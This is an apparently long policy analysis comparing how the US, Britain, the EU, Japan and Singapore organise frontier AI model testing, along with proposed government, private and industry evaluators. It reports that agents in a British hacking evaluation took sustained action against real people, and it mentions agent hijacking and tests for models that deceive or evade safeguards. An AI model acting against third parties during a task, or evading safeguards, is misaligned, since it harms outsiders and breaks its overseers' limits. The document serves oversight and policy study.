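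Transformer also compared system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. It found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none that the Center had discovered.

This is decent evidence that the British testers are useful to developers, but weaker evidence about the Center. A company decides what goes into its system card, and OpenAI left both governments' results out of its card for o1. The Center may also report some problems only in confidence, especially when it tests in classified settings. Companies have also credited the Center outside system cards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the Center had found a way to hijack its ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic said in 2026 that the Center had tested Fable's safeguards. The cards probably still reflect a real difference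 in output, but counting credits doesn't show how large it is.

#### An accident during testing

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations in a small number of runs of a hacking evaluation. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools that a real attacker would have. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

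An agency that only writes methods doesn't run this risk. A similar accident could hurt NIST more than a disputed score would, because victims outside the AI industry might blame the agency that certifies their reference materials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped the British institute fix its systems, and any American tester would need similar support.

### Seventeen days without access

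The British institute cannot make companies hand over their models, which mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cited Politico. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and explained the policy by saying, "Because they’re American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to organizations in the United States.

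The administration changed its mind in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days without access and conclude that the institute can no longer rely on getting early access. Britain would have to pass a law to require it, they write. Even a law might not help much with an unreleased American model, since the developer could delay selling it in Britain.

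The interruption is little help in deciding whether testing belongs in a standards body. Britain lost access because the developers are American, so the National Physical Laboratory would have lost it too. The Center is close to the companies, but its closeness to the White House is a problem.

### Britain's testers start writing standards

Britain's division of labor is also becoming less clear. The Treasury said the extra £120 million would pay for "developing technical standards" as well as testing and research. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency next year.

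Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further, suggesting that the institute help set requirements for private firms that evaluate AI used in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. They also want Inspect, the institute's free testing software, to become the industry's standard tool. They acknowledge that the government would have to widen the institute's remit and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

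The government seems to have turned to its testers because they have the experience, which fits the argument that people learn to write good methods by running tests. But this also creates the same conflict of roles in Britain that critics see at NIST. The British Standards Institution's committees could reduce that conflict by reviewing the institute's proposals in public.

### The EU's power to demand access

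The EU gave model testing to a regulator. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model even if the developer objects. The process works roughly like this:

1. The AI Office needs one of two grounds. Either the developer's documents are not enough to show whether it follows the law, or the office wants to investigate a "systemic risk", a large-scale danger from one of the most capable models. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt the second kind of investigation.
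2. It consults the AI Board, on which the member countries sit. It may also talk to the developer first about the developer's own tests and safeguards.
3. The Commission requests access to the model, if necessary including its source code. It has to give its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing.
4. The AI Office runs the tests, or the Commission appoints outside experts to run them. These experts have to be independent of AI developers.
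5. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

The duties of general-purpose model developers began on August 2, 2025, but models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to evaluate models and fine their developers began on August 2, 2026. The AI Office has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how well it uses them.

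Article 92 is mostly a backup, because developers of the most capable models must already test them, including by attacking them to find flaws. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet this duty and in many cases calls for independent evaluators. The AI Office can run its own tests to check a developer's claims but does not have to examine every release.

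The EU leaves detailed technical standards to CEN and CENELEC, private organizations made up of national standards bodies and committees. If the Commission accepts one of their standards, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. Their joint AI committee has concentrated on uses the law treats as high-risk, such as software for hiring, and it missed its original deadline of spring 2025. For general-purpose models, the code of practice serves in place of such standards, but the AI Office oversaw its drafting, so the regulator also has a large say in the method.

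The EU's approach solves one of Britain's problems, since a developer that sells a model in Europe cannot simply stop cooperating. The same approach probably would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1 in September, because the law mainly covers models on the EU market and Anthropic was offering that model only to American organizations.

Placing testing in the EU's AI Office also creates the problem that NIST's supporters worried about in 2023, because companies may share less with an office that can fine them than with the British institute, which can only give advice. If companies are just as open with the AI Office over the next few years, the case for keeping testers away from enforcement will look much weaker.

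### Japan and Singapore

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The agency is not a measurement institute, but it already ran a certification program for the security of computer products. At first the AI Safety Institute mainly wrote guidance. In September 2024 it published one guide on what to look for when evaluating AI safety and another on red-teaming. It has since begun testing models, and its October 2026 results on the hacking skills of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, gave governments an assessment from outside the United States and Britain.

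In 2024 Singapore's government named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The center does research on testing, while a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, writes much of the practical guidance for companies. Singapore tests models mostly with other countries. After the three-way exercise with the American and British institutes in 2024, it helped lead a joint test of whether models' safeguards work in ten languages, including Malay and Swahili. A small institute can contribute a lot by testing in these languages, because larger institutes have less reason to build such tests.

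Both countries separated testing from measurement, but neither has matched Britain's record of testing new American models before release. Separating the two evidently isn't enough to produce a large testing program.

### Why Britain's institute has done more

Britain runs a good testing program outside its standards and measurement bodies. Its AI Security Institute has tested dozens of models, found flaws that developers wanted to know about and published criticism of a leading American company. This weakens the claim that only NIST is suited to such work.

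But Britain's institute differs from the Center in too many other ways to show that separation caused its success. If it has six times the money and three times the staff, it has about twice as much money per employee, which can pay for more computing and better test tasks. Being part of NIST did not stop the Center from doing comparable work in the joint tests of 2024. The British institute had more private hacking tasks, but NIST could build more too if it had the staff.

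Political support may matter even more. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak deserved credit for setting up the institute, which Burnham called a "global asset" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He read out part of a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them, and promised to publish the letter that afternoon. In the United States, officials had told the Center in June to stop publishing its assessments.

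But the British institute isn't independent of politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Burnham had a reason to publicize the letter, because it supported his plans for the G20. A later prime minister who disliked the institute's findings could treat it much as the White House has treated the Center. Parliament has also had trouble holding the institute to account. In September the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, then offered a date when members would be away.

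The choice of host could matter most for hiring. The British government set up its institute to work like a start-up, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay. NIST froze hiring in 2024. A separate American agency might get more freedom over pay and recruitment, but Congress could also give the Center that freedom while keeping it at NIST.

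## Proposals to make the government the main evaluator, 2025 to 2026

Britain's testers have more money than the Center, and the EU's have more power. Several American proposals would give a government tester some of both. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, published two of them, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* and *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Two AI developers followed in June 2026, OpenAI with *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2 and Anthropic (2026) with its Advanced AI Framework on June 10. Members of Congress have also introduced bills.

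| Proposal | Who would test | Compulsory? | Who could stop a release | Where the testers would sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation's enlarged Center | The Center | No | Nobody | Commerce Department |
| Federation's National AI Laboratory | An outside organization under contract | No | Nobody | Outside the civil service, with Commerce funding |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The Center, plus certified private assessors | Yes, once the Center is ready | Nobody | The Center, under a cabinet secretary |
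| Anthropic's framework | Private evaluators, perhaps the government later | Yes | An agency or a court | Left open |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The Center | No | Nobody | NIST, while officials study a move |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Yes | Developers must submit models before release | Energy Department |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | Developers must give the NSA access before release | NSA |

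### A bigger Center or a separate laboratory

The Federation's first plan would enlarge the Center into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. At the size the Federation recommends, it would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The low end of that yearly range is more than four times the Center's 2026 funding of about $15 million. The Federation expects even a minimal version to need substantially more than the $10 million a year the Center had in mid-2025.

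The Federation's plan includes a secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks. The isolation is meant to protect models' weights, which some tests require. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who obtained them could run a copy of the model, so foreign spies would have good reason to steal them. The facility could be fairly small, since the Federation cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Energy Department laboratories would provide computers for less sensitive work.

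With such a facility, NIST could test closed American models much as it tests face recognition software, on its own machines and without showing developers the questions. But developers would have to hand over their most valuable property, and the Center would have no power to demand it. The Federation only asks the White House to study whether existing laws provide that power.

Congress would also make the Center's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings in the President's Daily Brief, a classified intelligence summary. The Center's tests of Fable had little influence on the decision to take it offline, so a formal channel could be useful, and it would leave a better record than informal reports to a White House office. As a check on the Center, Congress's auditors would review it after three years and the National Academies would examine its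 science, much as an Academy committee examined the battery tests in 1953.

The Federation designed its second plan partly to get around federal pay rules. Commerce would fund a National AI Laboratory and choose an outside organization to run it, as NASA does with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. New PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers get five times the limit or more. A laboratory outside the civil service could pay more than an agency can. A small version would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

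The Center would stay at NIST, coordinate standards and oversee the laboratory, which would run regular evaluations and research new methods. NIST would keep some influence over testing without employing most of the testers. But such laboratories take about 18 months to set up, and the Federation acknowledges past complaints about officials micromanaging them and about laboratories taking on work beyond their original purpose. A commerce secretary could not fire the laboratory's scientists directly, but could cut their budget or give the contract to someone else.

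### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI proposes making testing compulsory in stages. Congress would first make the Center permanent, fund it properly, speed up its hiring and give it access to classified computers. Once the Center had enough experts, developers would have to submit their most capable models before public release. The Center would test the models' abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. Developers would still decide whether to release a model, but they would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. If the Center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

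Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan objects that the deadline rule would make testing weakest when the Center was busiest, because a staff shortage would amount to permission to release. Khan would prefer a time-limited extension.

OpenAI's worry is also reasonable, since encryption vendors at one point waited about two years for the government's part of a routine review. A single extension of about two weeks would limit both problems, provided the clock started only when the Center had full access to the model. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by answering questions slowly.

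The Center would have no veto, but the government could still pressure developers in other ways. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can force a model offline with export controls. Neither is a good substitute for a decision based on the test results. As Khan points out, publishing a warning does not prevent a dangerous release, and a lawsuit afterward cannot undo a catastrophe. OpenAI's later statement, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called for "preventing harm before it occurs", but under the company's blueprint, the developer would make the final decision about whether to do that.

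### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI models to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do, citing the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the example to follow, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. However, the FAA leaves much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees, so aviation is a mixed example of government testing.

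Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models and publish a review. The government would not have to certify each model. Anthropic expects private organizations to do much of the evaluation at first, but writes that a government service could eventually supplement or replace them.

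For enforcement, Anthropic offers a set of options. An agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One possible limit would keep the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. It would first have to find one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
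- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the risk assessment or evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency might also have to ask a court for the penalty, with temporary measures available in an emergency.

Two days after Anthropic published this, the government forced the company's newest models offline. Under the strictest of these limits, officials would have needed one of the four violations and a court's approval, or a temporary order that a court could reverse. Such protection would benefit Anthropic and any other developer that an administration disliked.

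The limit would be hard to combine with government testing, though, because an agency that both tested a model and ordered it off the market would be acting on its own view of the risk. Congress could avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate agencies. The Bureau and the Post Office divided the jobs this way in the AD-X2 affair, but the seller and the commerce secretary still blamed the tester.

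### The bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act would mainly make the existing Center permanent. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it with cosponsors from both parties on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

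Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer reported another obstacle, a House rule that keeps new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million. The science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the Center could hire.

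The committee did accept amendments on standards for AI agents, on research into how models reach their answers, and on tracking how far AI is automating AI research. It gave the Center more work without raising its funding or hiring cap.

The full House does not seem to have voted on the bill. AIP's tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the June 25 committee vote as the latest action. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A similar Senate bill would also keep the Center at NIST with mostly voluntary testing, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

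Two other bills would make testing compulsory and assign it to someone other than NIST. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would have 90 days to set up the program, which seems far too short to hire specialists and get them security clearances.

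The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the review to the NSA. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the agency would get full access to models before release and test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would add weapons testing to the mainly cyber work that Trump gave the NSA in June, and make developers' cooperation compulsory.

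In September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking into public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the November election. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups also asked Senate leaders for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits, but did not insist that the government run the audits.

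Other senators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a developer was meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models. If Commerce received both powers, developers would have reason to treat the Center as part of a regulator even if it only ran the tests.

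### Moving the Center out of NIST

The AI Security and Innovation Act also calls for a study of whether to move the Center out of NIST, either to another Commerce Department office or into its own agency within the department. The study would also consider whether the Center needs more money and legal powers. The draft Great American AI Act would move the Center without first requiring a study.

A separate agency within Commerce could report directly to the secretary, as OpenAI wants, and might hire faster. A political fight over one of its tests might also be less likely to harm NIST's unrelated measurement work. But the Center would lose its close connection to NIST's statisticians, who helped write its guidance on benchmark scores. It would also lose a layer between its staff and a cabinet secretary, though that layer gave little protection in 2026, when the White House removed a director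 after four days.

The Energy Department has a better claim to run the testing than another office in Commerce. It has supercomputers, weapons experts and secure laboratories, and it has no general duty to promote American business. Ten of its national laboratories already belonged to the Center's TRAINS taskforce in 2024. Compulsory testing for nuclear risks would probably have to involve the department wherever the Center was housed.

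The Department of Energy would have its own conflicts of interest. Transformer notes that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its partners' models. It also inherited part of the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974 because the same agency was promoting and regulating nuclear power. Energy might also keep more results secret. If Congress moved all the testing there, NIST would only write methods, and its staff would need access to Energy's test transcripts to learn what goes wrong. The Center could get much of the benefit by borrowing Energy's experts and computers, as the Federation proposes.

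Some lawmakers have also considered the War Department, for its knowledge of military uses of AI, and the State Department, for its knowledge of diplomacy. The case for either is weaker. The War Department buys AI systems and had a dispute with Anthropic over how it could use them. The State Department has useful contacts abroad but is a less obvious place for a technical laboratory.

### Five developers and the comparison with FedRAMP

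OpenAI wants the Center to certify private assessors, who would examine developers regularly between releases. Separate private auditors would check each year whether developers were following the rules. Khan compares this approach to FedRAMP, the cloud-security program. A cloud company typically hires an approved private assessor, which checks its service against security requirements from a NIST catalog. Government officials then use the assessor's report to decide whether to authorize the service. Federal agencies use hundreds of cloud services, and the government would struggle to examine them all itself.

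Khan argues that this reason for using private assessors hardly applies to frontier AI, because there are only about five leading developers. The government would first have to help create a private assessment industry, write standards for it and certify its members. It could instead put that effort into its own testers, who would not depend on fees from the companies they tested and could work more easily with classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. A government assessor might therefore be quicker to set up and more independent.

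The small number of developers also makes private assessors less independent in a way that Khan does not discuss. An assessor with five possible clients could lose a fifth of its market by publishing one harsh report, while a firm that inspects hundreds of cloud companies would lose little if one client left. Assigning assessors at random or paying them from a shared fund could reduce this problem, but either would take time to organize.

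Khan's claim about speed is less certain. The Center already has staff and agreements with five developers, a big advantage over a new industry. But some private evaluators already exist too, and they can hire without federal pay limits. Khan lists other delays a government tester would face, including security clearances and arrangements for sharing secret data between agencies.

Testers also need more than independence from developers. In June 2026 officials reportedly told the Center to stop publishing assessments, an order they could not have given a private laboratory as easily. Government testers may also come from the companies they test, because few other people have the necessary experience. Khan therefore wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods before staff move between industry and government.

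Private assessors can work for cloud security partly because of volume and partly because FedRAMP gives them a detailed list of requirements, so they can do much of the work without inventing new tests. Frontier AI has no equally settled list. Until it does, if five private firms ran the tests, each could have a different idea of what counts as dangerous.

The usual reply to Khan is that the number of developers is a poor guide to the number of tests. A company may release several versions of a model, change its safeguards or give it new tools. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, two more models in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. Developers also use powerful models internally before releasing them, and a rule that applies only at release would not cover that use. Khan accepts that versions and internal deployments could multiply and considers a mix of government and private testing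 reasonable.

### How many testers the government would need

As a rough illustration, suppose developers release 25 models a year that need testing in four risk areas, and testing each model in each area takes six people four weeks. The total is 25 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 2,400 person-weeks a year. If each person works 44 weeks a year after leave, holidays and training, the government would need about 55 full-time staff. At $400,000 each for pay, benefits, ordinary computing and overhead, they would cost $22 million a year.

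That is about one and a half times the Center's present funding and slightly more than the $20 million in the House bill. But the Center also writes guidance, studies Chinese models and works with foreign institutes. If it spent half of a $20 million budget on these other jobs, it could fully test about 11 models a year. Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Change | Full-time staff | Cost per year |
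|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | $22 million |
| 10 models instead of 25 | 22 | $9 million |
| 100 models, including new versions and internal deployments | 218 | $87 million |
| 25 full tests, plus 75 short checks with two people for one week per risk area | 68 | $27 million |
| Ten people for eight weeks per risk area | 182 | $73 million |
| $700,000 per person | 55 | $38 million |

The growing number of versions therefore matters much less if most of them need only a short check. Adding 75 short checks raises the cost by a quarter, while adding 75 full tests would quadruple it. It is hard to decide which models can safely get the short check, because a new tool or a weaker filter can make an old model more dangerous. OpenAI calls for clear thresholds for retesting but does not propose any.

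The yearly average also doesn't show busy periods. With 55 staff, the government would have roughly two teams of 24 at work at any time, enough to test two models at once. On average, about 1.9 models (25 × 4/52) would need testing at a time. If releases came at random, the number would follow a Poisson distribution, and more than two models would need testing about 30% of the time. Four teams would have too many models to test only about 5% of the time, but would require about 113 staff and cost about $45 million a year.

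Real releases may cluster more than randomly timed ones because companies compete. In June 2026, Anthropic, Z.ai and OpenAI all released major models within three weeks. During a rush like that, OpenAI's deadline rule could let American companies release models before the government finished evaluating them.

None of these totals includes the Federation's secure facility. Khan expects experts and classified computing to be the main expenses, since running a finished model costs much less than training one. The $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed would pay for the four teams and leave $55 million for other work, but it would not by itself let the Center match industry salaries. Britain's institute has hired more than 100 technical staff while paying less than the leading developers, so lower pay does not make hiring impossible. An American center would also need Congress to raise or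 remove the hiring cap that the House committee left in its bill.

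## Proposals to give testing to private or industry bodies, 2026

Congress would not need to hire most of those testers if private organizations did the work. Three proposals from 2026 take this approach but differ on who writes the rules, who pays and what the Center still does. Meanwhile, three AI developers began planning a body of their own.

### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act

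The Great American AI Act is a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would take the Center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 through 2029, nearly seven times its present funding. The summary in Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* adds that the Center could collect fees and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. The Center would go on evaluating AI systems and writing voluntary guidelines. It would also license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. The process would go roughly like this:

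1. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue publishes a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally.
2. The developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it "sufficient access" to company materials.
3. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. IAPP's *A view from DC* says this would happen twice a year.
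4. The auditor reports to the Center and can refer violations to the US attorney general. State attorneys general can ask to receive the reports too.
5. The Center can revoke the license of an auditor that lacks independence, uses obsolete methods or breaks the rules.

This is auditing rather than model evaluation, so an auditor might approve a developer after reading its test records, without testing the model itself. The Center could presumably prevent this through its licensing rules. The developer also writes the framework, so the auditor would partly be checking the company against promises it chose for itself. Checking whether the framework is good enough is therefore more valuable, but much harder. Even then, as Transformer notes, the developer would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

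NIST would keep some AI work after losing the Center. It would write a template for documenting models, run a prize competition for benchmarks that measure how far AI can automate jobs, and set up testbeds with the Energy Department. This work is closer to NIST's traditional role, but many of the people who learned to write good test methods by running tests would work elsewhere.

The draft's prospects are poor. For three years, it would override state laws aimed at the development of AI models, and most Democrats found this too broad. Some Republicans also object, and Representative Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By July the sponsors had not formally introduced the draft and were trying to pass parts of it separately. Congress might return to the licensing section after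 the midterm elections, according to Transformer.

Roll Call reported that the Center's authority under the draft would also end three years after enactment. A firm that spent the first year hiring virologists and getting a license could count on only about two years of business, a weak basis for a new industry.

### An industry body modeled on FINRA

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them and can punish them. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

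In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Developers would submit these models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the procedure had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States.

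The tests would cover hacking, biology and other serious dangers, including signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so nobody could tune a model to pass. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Industry would provide most of the money, because Hassabis wants the body to be able to afford top researchers and large amounts of computing.

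This body would be a more powerful tester than the Center has ever been. Hassabis expects it to work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security, but he does not mention NIST or the Center. It would also write the test methods, which critics of NIST's testing want NIST to keep doing. NIST could therefore lose both testing and writing methods under this plan.

Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end" and said he was hearing "very positive" things from the administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agreed with him that outsiders should test frontier models before release.

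The comparison with FINRA has two weaknesses. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion is a serious threat, whereas an AI developer could leave a voluntary body. FINRA also has thousands of members, so it can anger any one of them with little risk. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally and one left, the body would lose a fifth of its budget and all access to that developer's models.

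Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Competitors that agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law, so the body would probably need explicit government support to do this.

### Separate money for rules, tools and tests

A third design came from three people with experience in government and technology policy. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer. Elham Tabassi, the Center's first chief technology officer, was also NIST's chief AI advisor. Kat Duffy runs an AI program at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body like FINRA could work, but want to split the job into three parts with separate funding:

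- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies would go into this work.
- **Shared tools** let different evaluators produce comparable results. AI companies would pay for these through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluations** would go to institutions that serve the public interest. For example, the RAND Corporation could contribute its experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, its knowledge of civil rights. Together they would coordinate evaluators in governments, universities and other nonprofits.

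In the same agreement, the AI companies would also commit to providing money and model access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

Of the three designs, this one guards most carefully against conflicts of interest, because companies could pay for the test equipment without influencing what counts as a pass. It still needs neutral funding. Congress is the obvious source, and NIST is already a publicly funded body that writes specifications. Nguyen and colleagues do not name NIST for any of the three jobs, although they want "a measurement science group" to help draft the full plan. Their choice of RAND could also be controversial, since members of the House Science Committee objected in 2023 when NIST planned to give RAND a grant for AI safety research.

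| | Great American AI Act | Hassabis's body | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Developers write frameworks, the Center writes voluntary guidelines | The industry body | A group without industry money |
| Who tests or audits | Licensed private auditors, with some evaluations by the Center | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Public-interest institutions |
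| Who pays for it | The audited developers | Mostly industry | Industry pays for shared tools and makes multiyear commitments |
| How testers get access | Legal duty | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release | Multiyear agreements |
| The Center's role | Licenses the auditors | None named | None named |

### The companies start without the government

For a while the White House seemed likely to adopt something like Hassabis's plan. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from July that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards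 among themselves before the government got more involved.

OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

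SAFA's rules would cover pre-release tests, reports of safety incidents and the qualifications of outside auditors. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had yet explained how SAFA would enforce them. Without compulsory membership or supervision by the SEC, SAFA would lack much of what gives FINRA its authority.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, and nobody had settled how SAFA and the Center would divide the work. Some members doubted that the Center had enough resources for the growing amount of testing and wanted more evaluations in addition to those it already does. Congress's reluctance to fund the Center is therefore an argument for a private alternative.

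Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the founders will write rules that keep competitors out. The field is small: the list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on its list for senior posts.

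#### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

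The external auditor would check the company's controls, much as under the Great American AI Act, but no agency would license the auditor. None of the four layers gives NIST or the Center a role. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

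Supporters of self-regulation were fairly pleased with the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it a positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Earlier that month, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) had argued for independent standard-setting and auditing because he distrusted a regulator under White House control. The Center's experience that summer makes his concern reasonable, but the accord only partly meets his demand because the companies would set the standards themselves.

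#### Clayton's task force

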